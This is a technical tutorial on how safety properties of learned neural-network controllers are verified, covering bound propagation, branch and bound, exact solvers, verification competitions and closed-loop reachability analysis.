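# Formal and semi-formal safety evaluation of learned controllers: what each guarantees and when it is enough to deploy

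## Learned controllers, safety properties and three kinds of evidence

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that chooses the actions of a machine. Its input is what the machine senses, such as the distances to nearby walls, and its output is the machine's next action, such as turning left or braking. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines how the network links the two by adjusting its weights until the machine performs well. Researchers have trained such controllers for mobile robots, robot arms and drones, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, expect them in household and medical assistants too. They also note that these networks are hard to interpret, often fail in settings unlike their training, and can make errors when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input.

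Safety evaluation means finding out whether such a controller will ever choose a dangerous action, or how often. Formal verification means trying to prove that it never does so for any input in a stated set. Semi-formal evaluation also checks a precisely stated property, but does so partly by sampling. Statistical evaluation means running the machine and counting failures. The three approaches produce different kinds of statement that are easy to confuse.

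### What reward measures

Engineers often train neural-network controllers by reinforcement learning. The network starts with random weights. At each time step it receives the current sensor readings and picks an action, and a simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward, for example +1 for reaching a target, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. After many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that were followed by a high total reward more likely, then repeats the process. This increases the expected total reward, which is an average over attempts. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such training meets requirements only in expectation and guarantees nothing about how the trained network, or policy, will behave in deployment.

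A high average reward can hide rare crashes. Under the rewards above, a policy that cuts close to walls might save five steps on every run and crash once in 10,000 runs. The saved steps add 0.05 to the reward of each run, while the crashes subtract about 0.0011 on average. Training will therefore favour the shortcut, and the reward curve will show an improvement.

In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) trained networks to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. They tracked the success rate and the share of certain risky inputs on which the network turned the right way. Late in training, around epoch 25,000, that share dropped while the robot kept reaching its targets. The networks had begun to take shorter paths closer to obstacles. They concluded that standard scores such as total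 reward are "not informative enough" to judge a model by.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and selected the best five for each. On the simpler task, a two-dimensional world with obstacles, the five reached the target in 91% to 97% of trials and had no collisions in 100 random trials. Formal verification then found inputs on which each of the five could hit a wall. A separate measurement of the same policies recorded collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If those percentages count trials, even the worst of the five would complete 100 trials without a collision slightly more than half the time, so the clean record was weak evidence of safety. Two years earlier, *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) had reported a similar pattern, with 752 collision-prone policies among seemingly equivalent candidates and only two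 that passed every check. These verification results show that unsafe inputs exist, but not how often the robot would meet them, which may be hardly ever.

### From a sentence to a property

A safety property is a precise statement of what must hold: for every input in a given set, the output or the later states stay within given limits. Take the sentence "if an obstacle is close on the right, never turn right". The robot in the 2020 experiments had 21 inputs, namely 19 distance readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1 plus the heading and distance of the target. It had three outputs, one score each for turning left, going straight and turning right, and it took the action with the highest score. To make the sentence precise, an engineer has to decide what "close" means (a right-hand reading below 0.1, say) and let all the other inputs take any value they can. The property then reads:

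*For every input whose right-hand reading is below 0.1, the score for "turn right" is lower than at least one of the other two scores.*

The "if" part describes the situations that count, and the "then" part describes the required behaviour. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call this the assumption/guarantee style in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* and describe it as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. Verification tools usually work on the negation, searching for an input that satisfies the "if" part and breaks the "then" part. They return SAT ("satisfiable") if such a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT is the good result.

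This property concerns the network at a single instant. The robot also moves forward at a constant speed, so it could obey the rule, go straight on and still scrape the wall. To rule out a collision, an engineer has to consider the closed loop of the controller and the physical system it acts on, in which each action changes the controller's next input. A closed-loop property has the form "from every starting position in this set, the robot never touches a wall". Checking it requires both the network and a model of how the robot moves. Farrell and colleagues accordingly treat verifying a trained network and verifying a control system that contains one as separate problems with separate tools.

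### A controller small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to make the differences between the methods visible. Its inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between 0 and 1, so the set of all possible inputs is a square with sides of length 1. The network computes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = c − (h1 + h2)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. It is the standard nonlinear function in modern networks. Without a nonlinear function between them, stacked layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The output y counts as unsafe when it is negative, and the constant c sets the margin.

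At most one of the two hidden units is above zero at any time, so their sum is simply the distance between x1 and x2, and y = c − |x1 − x2|. That distance never exceeds 1 on the square. With c = 1.5 the output is always at least 0.5, and the controller is safe everywhere. With c = 0.9 it fails wherever the two inputs differ by more than 0.9. At the point (1, 0), for example, y = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The failing inputs form two small triangles, one at the corner (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). Each has two sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.005, so together they make up 1% of the square. (A toy example in Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, has the same shape: a network on the unit square that must keep y from going negative, with a counterexample at (1, 0).)

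A verification method is sound if it never reports a property as true when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. For the toy controller, a sound but incomplete method might return "unknown" when c = 1.5, but it can never return "safe" when c = 0.9. Formal tools typically achieve soundness by over-approximation. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, plus some that it cannot, and check that larger set against the limits.

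Now suppose someone tries 20 random points and reports "safe" if all of them pass. With c = 0.9, all 20 pass about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power 20), and each time the report is wrong, so this check is unsound. Engineers call a deliberate search for failures falsification. It is still useful because a single failure proves the system unsafe, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, finding no counterexample does not guarantee that the system is correct.

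### Three claims that sound alike

The evidence for a controller usually ends up as one of three sentences.

| Claim | What it covers | Where chance comes in | What one unsafe input does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input in this set breaks the property | Every point of the set | Nowhere | Refutes it |
| With confidence α, at least a fraction R of this set is safe | The volume of the set | The random choice of test inputs | Nothing, as long as the unsafe share is at most 1 − R |
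| With confidence α, a run fails with probability at most p | Runs of the machine in use | The random choice of test runs, and the situations that later runs meet | Nothing, as long as failures are rare enough |

The claim about every input is the only one without a number for risk. It is true for the toy controller with c = 1.5 and false for the one with c = 0.9, no matter how small the failing corners are.

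The claim about volume comes from a sampling argument that Marzari and colleagues take from Wilks (1942). Suppose we draw n inputs uniformly at random from the set and all of them are safe. If less than a fraction R of the set were safe, each draw would have had a probability below R of passing, and all n would have passed with probability below Rⁿ. The confidence that at least a fraction R of the set is safe is therefore α = 1 − Rⁿ. For R = 0.99 and α = 0.95, this requires 299 samples. The argument is appealing because it does not depend on the network's size or inner workings. But when R = 1, α is zero for every n, so the argument gives no confidence that the whole set is safe, however many samples pass.

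The confidence level α = 0.95 is how often the method avoids wrongly claiming that at least 99% is safe, not the probability that a particular controller is safe. Imagine many controllers whose safe share is just under 99%, each tested on 299 random inputs. About 5% of them will pass every test, and the claim will be false for those. The other 95% will fail at least one test, so nobody will make the claim for them.

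The claim about runs has the same statistical form, but it counts whole runs of the closed loop. The tester draws these runs from the operating distribution, which describes how often each situation occurs when the controller is in use. Engineers often specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work reliably, and the operating distribution adds a frequency to each condition. The share of inputs that fail can therefore differ from how often the controller fails in use. The toy controller's failing corners take up 1% of the square. If x1 and x2 come from two sensors that nearly always agree, the machine may never reach those corners, but if some common fault sends one reading to 1 and the other to 0, it may reach them every day. Corsi and colleagues warn that their own figures "do not measure the true probability of a property violation" in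 ordinary use. Confidence bounds from test runs avoid this problem only if the test runs resemble real use.

### A proved probability and an estimated one

A percentage in a safety report can come from a proof about a probability rather than a statistical estimate, in which case it has no confidence level. We can show this again with the toy controller with c = 0.9.

If every point of the square is equally likely, we can bound the probability of a safe output by dividing the square into 625 cells, 25 along each side. The difference between x1 and x2 is largest at a corner of a cell, so checking the corners proves whether the whole cell is safe. Of the 625 cells, 613 are safe, two at the corners of the square are unsafe throughout, and the remaining 10 are mixed. The probability of a safe output is therefore between 613/625 (98.08%) and 623/625 (99.68%), and the true value is 99%. A finer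 grid would narrow this range.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for real networks whose inputs carry Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Its algorithm divides the input space into boxes and uses a sound verifier to label each one safe, unsafe or undecided. The Gaussian distribution gives the exact probability that an input falls in each box. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The algorithm then splits the most probable undecided box and repeats until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold. It uses random samples only to guess where the border between safe and unsafe inputs lies, which helps it choose where to split. A bad guess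 slows the algorithm but leaves the limits valid. Li and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks that included a rocket-landing controller and ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampling to obtain bounds on the network's output. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at most a fraction 1 − R of points violate these bounds. An unlucky sample can produce bounds that a larger fraction violates. The limits that Li and colleagues compute do not carry this risk, but they assume that the noise follows a bell curve. If the real noise has a different distribution, their proof is still valid but does not apply to the machine.

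### The word "semi-formal"

Chip designers used the term "semi-formal" well before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *A semi-formal verification methodology*, Lu and Li (2001) used formal techniques on a few difficult blocks of a design, then used the results in random simulation of the whole system. Bingham and Hu also used the term in *Semi-formal Bounded Model Checking* (2002).

*An Experience of Complex Design Validation*, by Agbaria, Carmi and colleagues at Intel, illustrates the compromise with a queue that takes 200 clock cycles to fill. An exhaustive search to that depth is infeasible. Instead, the user names waypoints (a quarter full, half full, three-quarters full), and a formal engine starts a new search from each one to find a path to the next. This gets deep into the design quickly but ignores most other routes. It found important bugs that many weeks of simulation had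 missed, though the Intel team warn that finding no bug does not show that the design is correct. *A Survey of Hybrid Techniques for Functional Verification*, by Bhadra, Abadir and colleagues (2007), describes any mixture of formal and informal techniques as "incomplete", meaning that it can miss errors. In neural network verification, a method that misses an error and then reports "safe" is called unsound, so "incomplete" means something different in the two fields.

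Corsi and colleagues applied the term "semi-formal" to learned controllers in 2020. They kept the formally stated property and the systematic splitting of the input region, but estimated the network's output range on each piece from sampled points. Semi-formal evaluation in this sense replaces at least one sound step with sampling or estimation and keeps the rest of the formal method.

Other authors use "semi-formal" differently. Manganaris and colleagues speak of "formal and semi-formal methods" for robots without drawing a sharp line between the two. In *VALU3S Vocabulary*, the glossary of a European project on automated systems, Smrčka (2022) defines semi-formal analysis as any evaluation by structured means that does not end in a mathematical proof, which includes model-based analysis of security threats. ASAM uses "semi-formal notation" for its language for describing safety designs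 under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) applies the term to a prompt template that makes a language model state its premises, trace each test and write out a conclusion when it reviews code. None of the last three uses involves a sampled share R or a confidence α, so an engineer who finds "semi-formal" in a safety document has to check whether it refers to an estimate or to something else, such as a diagram.

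## Proving a property of the network on its own

To prove that a controller never produces an unsafe output on a set of inputs, a verifier (a program that performs formal verification) needs a lower bound on the output that holds for the whole set. Even a small box of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so the verifier computes with the whole box at once instead of testing inputs one by one. At this stage, it treats the network as a function from inputs to outputs, without modeling the machine the network steers.

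### Interval bound propagation

The simplest form of bound propagation pushes a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Take the toy controller with c = 1.5 and let the inputs range over the whole square:

1. x1 and x2 each lie in [0, 1], so x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], and so does x2 − x1.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1].
3. The sum h1 + h2 lies in [0, 2].
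4. The output y = 1.5 − (h1 + h2) lies in [−0.5, 1.5].

The true range is [0.5, 1.5]. The computed range contains it, as soundness requires, but also includes negative numbers, so it does not prove the property. The range becomes too wide in step 3, because interval arithmetic does not track that h1 and h2 depend on the same two inputs. h1 reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 0) and h2 only at (0, 1), so step 3 adds two worst cases that cannot occur together.

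Cutting the square in two at x1 = 0.5 tightens the bound. If x1 lies in [0, 0.5], then x1 − x2 is at most 0.5, so h1 is at most 0.5 while h2 can still reach 1. Their sum is at most 1.5, so y is at least 0. In the other half, h1 can reach 1 and h2 is at most 0.5, so the bound is again 0. The two halves cover the square, so y ≥ 0 everywhere on it. Cutting x2 at 0.5 as well raises the lower bound to 0.5 in all four quarters, which is the true minimum of y.

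With c = 0.9 the property is false, so no amount of cutting will prove it. A complete method must then return a counterexample, which it can find by considering what each ReLU does. In the half of the square where x1 is at least x2, h2 is zero and the output is linear. That half is a triangle, and a linear function on a triangle takes its lowest value at a corner, which here is the failing point (1, 0).

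### Linear relaxation

Intervals forget which inputs a value came from. The CROWN family of methods avoids much of this loss by bounding each ReLU with straight lines rather than constants. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then for any slope α between 0 and 1,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. If the range does not straddle zero, the ReLU equals either z or 0 throughout and needs no approximation.

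In the toy controller, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding the bounds cancels the inputs and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1. With c = 1.5, this gives y ≥ 0.5, the exact minimum, without any cutting. With c = 0.9, it gives y ≥ −0.1, so the property remains undecided until we evaluate the network at (1, 0).

For larger networks the calculation runs backwards, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in a tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It starts with the output written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds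 the output anywhere in the box. Its minimum is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller.

One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient in training. It needs l and u for every hidden unit, which the verifier can get by running the same procedure with that unit as the output. α-CROWN refines this by adjusting the slopes α to make the final bound as high as possible. The bound is looser for a deep network than for the toy controller, because every ReLU whose input range straddles zero adds some slack, and the slack builds up from layer to layer.

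### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. This procedure is called branch and bound, and we did it by hand when we cut the square. The verifier α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It can cut either the longest side of a box or the side whose width times its coefficient in a·x + b is largest, since that input affects the bound most.

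Smaller boxes let the lines fit the ReLUs more closely and leave fewer ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative. In the quarter of the toy square where x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 is at least 0.5, x1 − x2 is never positive, so h1 is always 0, h2 is exactly x2 − x1, and no approximation is needed.

A verifier can also split on a ReLU, assuming z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including these assumptions in the linear bounds. Splitting on ReLUs suits image networks, which have thousands of pixel ranges, too many to cut one by one. It is also guaranteed to finish, because a network has finitely many ReLUs and becomes linear once all of them are decided. Cutting only the inputs can go on forever if the true minimum is exactly on the limit, because the bound may keep getting closer to the limit without reaching it.

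In practice, a verifier often doesn't need most of these methods. In the usual sequence described in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, it first runs a quick search for a counterexample, using gradient descent to push many candidate inputs towards a violation. If that fails, a single pass of bound propagation may prove the property. The verifier starts branch and bound only if neither step works, and returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

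### Exact encodings and Reluplex

An older approach writes the network and the negated property as one system of constraints and gives it to a general solver. The weighted sums are already linear equations. Each ReLU h = ReLU(z), where z lies between bounds l and u, needs a variable b that is either 0 or 1 and four inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ub and h ≤ z − l(1 − b). These force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, which commercial solvers such as Gurobi handle. If the solver is allowed to set b to a fraction, the last two inequalities reduce to the upper line that CROWN uses, so the two approaches use the same approximation but differ in how they reduce its error.

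Satisfiability solvers can encode the same choice as a logical "or", but they did badly on neural networks because they had to work through the cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly. It gives each ReLU two variables, its input z and its output h, and lets them temporarily violate h = max(0, z). It repairs one violation at a time and splits into cases only when the same ReLU has needed five repairs. On eight simple test problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all of them and Gurobi solved three. Of the four satisfiability solvers, two solved two problems each and two solved none. The best verifiers now use bound propagation on GPUs, though α,β-CROWN still uses integer programming on some smaller networks.

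### Why the cost can explode

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a counterexample is easy to check once found, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. We can see why by turning one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause.

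The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Each clause gets a hidden unit. For the clause above, the unit is ReLU(r − p − q), which equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise, provided the inputs are 0 or 1. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The second output, y2, is used to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. It sums ½ − ReLU(p − ½) − ReLU(½ − p) over all the variables, and each term is zero when its variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property to verify is "no input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0". Its counterexamples are exactly the solutions of the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

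This is a worst-case result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a benchmark built on the same idea, with one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. Four of the competing tools solved all 100 of its problems, which had up to 100 variables.

The computation needed for a proof depends heavily on how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning that the range of their possible inputs straddles zero. With n undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ⁿ combinations to check, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 undecided ReLUs. But deciding a few often decides many others, and in Reluplex, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more ReLUs are undecided without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

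The number of inputs also limits how many on/off combinations of ReLUs can occur. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. With two inputs these boundaries are lines, and 50 lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 regions, far fewer than 2⁵⁰. With five inputs, the maximum for the same 50 ReLUs is about 2.4 million. For a network with ℓ layers, n units in each hidden layer and d inputs, the number of regions grows at most roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d.

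*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can be much faster than checking every region in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The running time still depends on the number of inputs, d, when the network is shallow, and on depth when d is fixed. This is fairly encouraging for controllers that read a few numbers, such as speeds and angles, but discouraging for those that read a camera image.

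### Properties that compare actions

Many controllers, like the robot, take the action with the highest score, so a bound on a single score proves little about which action they will take. Suppose that in some situation a hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, the score for turning left is 3h + 1, and the score for turning right is 3h. The left score ranges over [1, 4] and the right score over [0, 3]. Because these ranges overlap, bounding each score separately cannot show that the left score is higher, although it is always higher by exactly 1.

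The remedy is to add a node that computes left minus right and to bound that instead. Because the last layer is a weighted sum, the verifier can fold the subtraction into that layer's weights before it computes any bounds. The two terms in h cancel, and the new output is 1. The property "left beats right" becomes "this output is positive", which bound propagation can handle.

The robot's rule against turning right requires only that left or straight scores higher than right, so at every input either left minus right or straight minus right must be positive. A verifier can check both differences in each box and discard the box as soon as either has a positive lower bound. It need not be the same difference in every box. Alternatively, one more ReLU can combine the two differences, a and b, into a single output, since the larger of them equals b + ReLU(a − b). A rule that the robot must always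 turn left requires both left minus straight and left minus right to be positive everywhere, so the verifier proves them one at a time.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, and then trained neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes to replace the table. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out faults in a network between the tested points.

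The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advisory. The developers reduced the last two to a set of discrete values and trained a separate network for each combination, 45 in all. Each network therefore has five inputs, followed by six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Unlike the robot, ACAS Xu takes the advisory with the *lowest* score.

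The benchmark contains ten properties. Some examples:

- **Property 1:** if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold.
- **Property 2:** in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory.
- **Property 3:** if the intruder is directly ahead, in a given range of positions and speeds, the network never advises "clear of conflict".
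- **Property 5:** when another aircraft closes in from the left at short range, the advisory is "strong right".
- **Property 7:** if the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn.

The first property bounds a single output, and the others compare outputs. A network can violate a property and still behave acceptably. Reluplex found counterexamples to Property 2 in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property had not allowed for that.

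These networks also give a rough measure of progress. In 2017, Reluplex proved Property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2 hours 40 minutes each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved it for all 45, typically in about two seconds each. Reluplex could not settle Property 7, but α,β-CROWN showed it was false by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Some of the speed-up comes from GPUs rather than better algorithms.

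### What verifiers can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The contest has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

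α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. The headline percentage leans on one easy set, a benchmark of 1,080 small text-classification problems that the winner solved completely. Without it, the winner's share is 90.9%.

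SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, indicates how much these results depend on branch and bound, which it does not use. It searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation on the undivided input region, and then stops. It solved 1,551 instances, a little under half.

The benchmarks closest to control went well for the best tools:

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Tools that solved all |
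|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 3 |
| cersyve | Certify the safety of common control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft from simulated camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 | 9 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Certify the stability of a simplified drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 2 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Compute random functions in a special two-level structure | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 5 |

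In the smaller extended track, α,β-CROWN also answered all 50 instances of an adaptive cruise control benchmark. It proved 34 and rejected 16, while two other tools rejected 17, so at least one of them rejected an instance that α,β-CROWN proved. None of the tools lost points, apparently because of a new rule on numerical tolerance.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. LSNC-ReLU, one of the smallest, has 275, but only two tools solved all 80 of its instances. The next best solved 9, all by finding counterexamples. On the largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, some of which let only a single pixel change. LSNC-ReLU combines a controller, a model of the drone and a stability certificate in one network, and the proof must cover a wide region of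 states, which is much harder than covering a tiny neighbourhood of one image.

Unlike the other tools that solved all of LinearizeNN and TLL Verify Bench, SobolBox samples points, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". They were right on those two benchmarks, but two of its answers were wrong on a benchmark involving image generation. NeuralSAT aims for proofs, yet 94 of its answers were marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, so a theoretically sound method does not guarantee a reliable program.

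Of the 209 instances the winner did not solve, 207 come from networks that classify or generate images or detect objects in them. It solved 80% of the instances on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, and 63% on a set of image classifiers trained to be provable. The designer of that set had deliberately included instances that α,β-CROWN could not finish in 1,000 seconds. On traffic-sign recognition, the winner found counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any instance safe. The time limits for most benchmarks may total no more than six hours, so an instance often counts as unsolved after one or two minutes, but an engineer certifying one controller could let a verifier run for weeks.

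On the benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances. A tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported that all 200 properties hold. A "holds" verdict counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already removed the instances where a standard attack could find one, and they warn that this makes the benchmark a weak test of soundness. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score here. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every "holds" verdict, which a separate program could check.

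## Proving that the controller and the machine together stay safe

A car can crash even if a verifier has proved that its network always brakes when an obstacle is close. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, and the network brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 8 metres away. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so by the time the rule applies, no action can prevent the crash.

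*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "losing set" for the states from which a violation is unavoidable. If engineers knew this set, they could go back to checking single decisions, by proving that none takes the machine into it. But finding the set requires working out what happens many steps ahead, which is the original problem. Engineers mostly prove closed-loop safety either by computing every state the machine can reach or by finding a function over its states that rules out any path to an unsafe one.

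### Computing where the machine can go

Reachability analysis follows all trajectories at once by moving a whole set of states forward in time:

1. Start with a set of states that the machine might begin in, such as a box of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose anywhere in that set, using bound propagation.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could pass through before the controller's next update, and another for where it could be at that update.
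4. Check that the machine cannot have passed through an unsafe state.
5. Repeat from the new set.

The computed sets contain every real trajectory, so if none of them includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers. If one does include an unsafe state, the machine may actually be able to reach it, or the bounds may be too loose. The tool then has to find a real failing trajectory or return "unknown".

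The slack can grow very quickly. Suppose a machine has a single state x, its offset from where it should be, which starts anywhere between −1 and 1. At each step the controller adds a correction u = −0.5x, so x halves. Interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds this range to the range of x, which gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, when u always has the opposite sign to x. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58, while the real one is about ±0.001.

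Linear bounds help here for the same reason they help inside a network. Suppose a verifier shows that u lies within 0.05 of −0.5x. The next state then lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, and the computed range shrinks from ±1 to ±0.55, then to ±0.325, and eventually settles near ±0.1. Each step still adds some error, but the controller's correction now removes more of the old error than the step adds, until the range settles.

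Real machines follow curved paths, so many tools describe the reachable set with a Taylor model. This is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the remainder becomes large, the calculation degenerates into interval arithmetic and the error builds up rapidly. One remedy is shrink wrapping, which replaces the set with a slightly larger one that has no remainder. This loses some accuracy immediately but slows the growth of error later. The paper studies controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, not learned ones, but error accumulates in the same way with learned controllers.

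A finite calculation can sometimes prove safety for all future time. In the example with linear bounds, the set after one step, [−0.55, 0.55], lies inside the starting set, [−1, 1]. The analysis has already covered a step from every state in the smaller set, so the machine cannot leave [−1, 1] at any later step. In general, if the reachable set at step k + 1 lies inside the set at step k and no state reachable up to then is unsafe, the machine is safe forever. Kresse and colleagues call this an inductive fixed point.

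Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as in a car that changes gear. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Henzinger and others that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which means no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether it will ever reach a given state. A complete verifier for ReLU networks always finishes given enough time, but for closed loops in general, more computing power cannot guarantee an answer.

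### What the tools proved in 2026

The ARCH competition tests reachability tools every year on a shared set of closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks.

The cruise-control benchmark illustrates how much one of these proofs covers. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, which suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at its starting speed. All four tools proved this, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

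The proof covers infinitely many starting states and all 50 control decisions that follow from each. But it covers only one manoeuvre, with starting speeds that vary by 0.2 metres per second, and it ends while the car in front is still braking and travelling at about 23 metres per second. Covering the sixth second, or a start at 25 metres per second, would require another proof.

| Task | State variables | Controller | Time covered | Result |
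|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Driving a simple car to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved it |
| Driving round an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | All four proved it for one controller, two for another |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one could not |
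| Avoiding another aircraft | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks, each 5 layers of 20 | 10 s | Depends on the initial descent rate |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool settled it |

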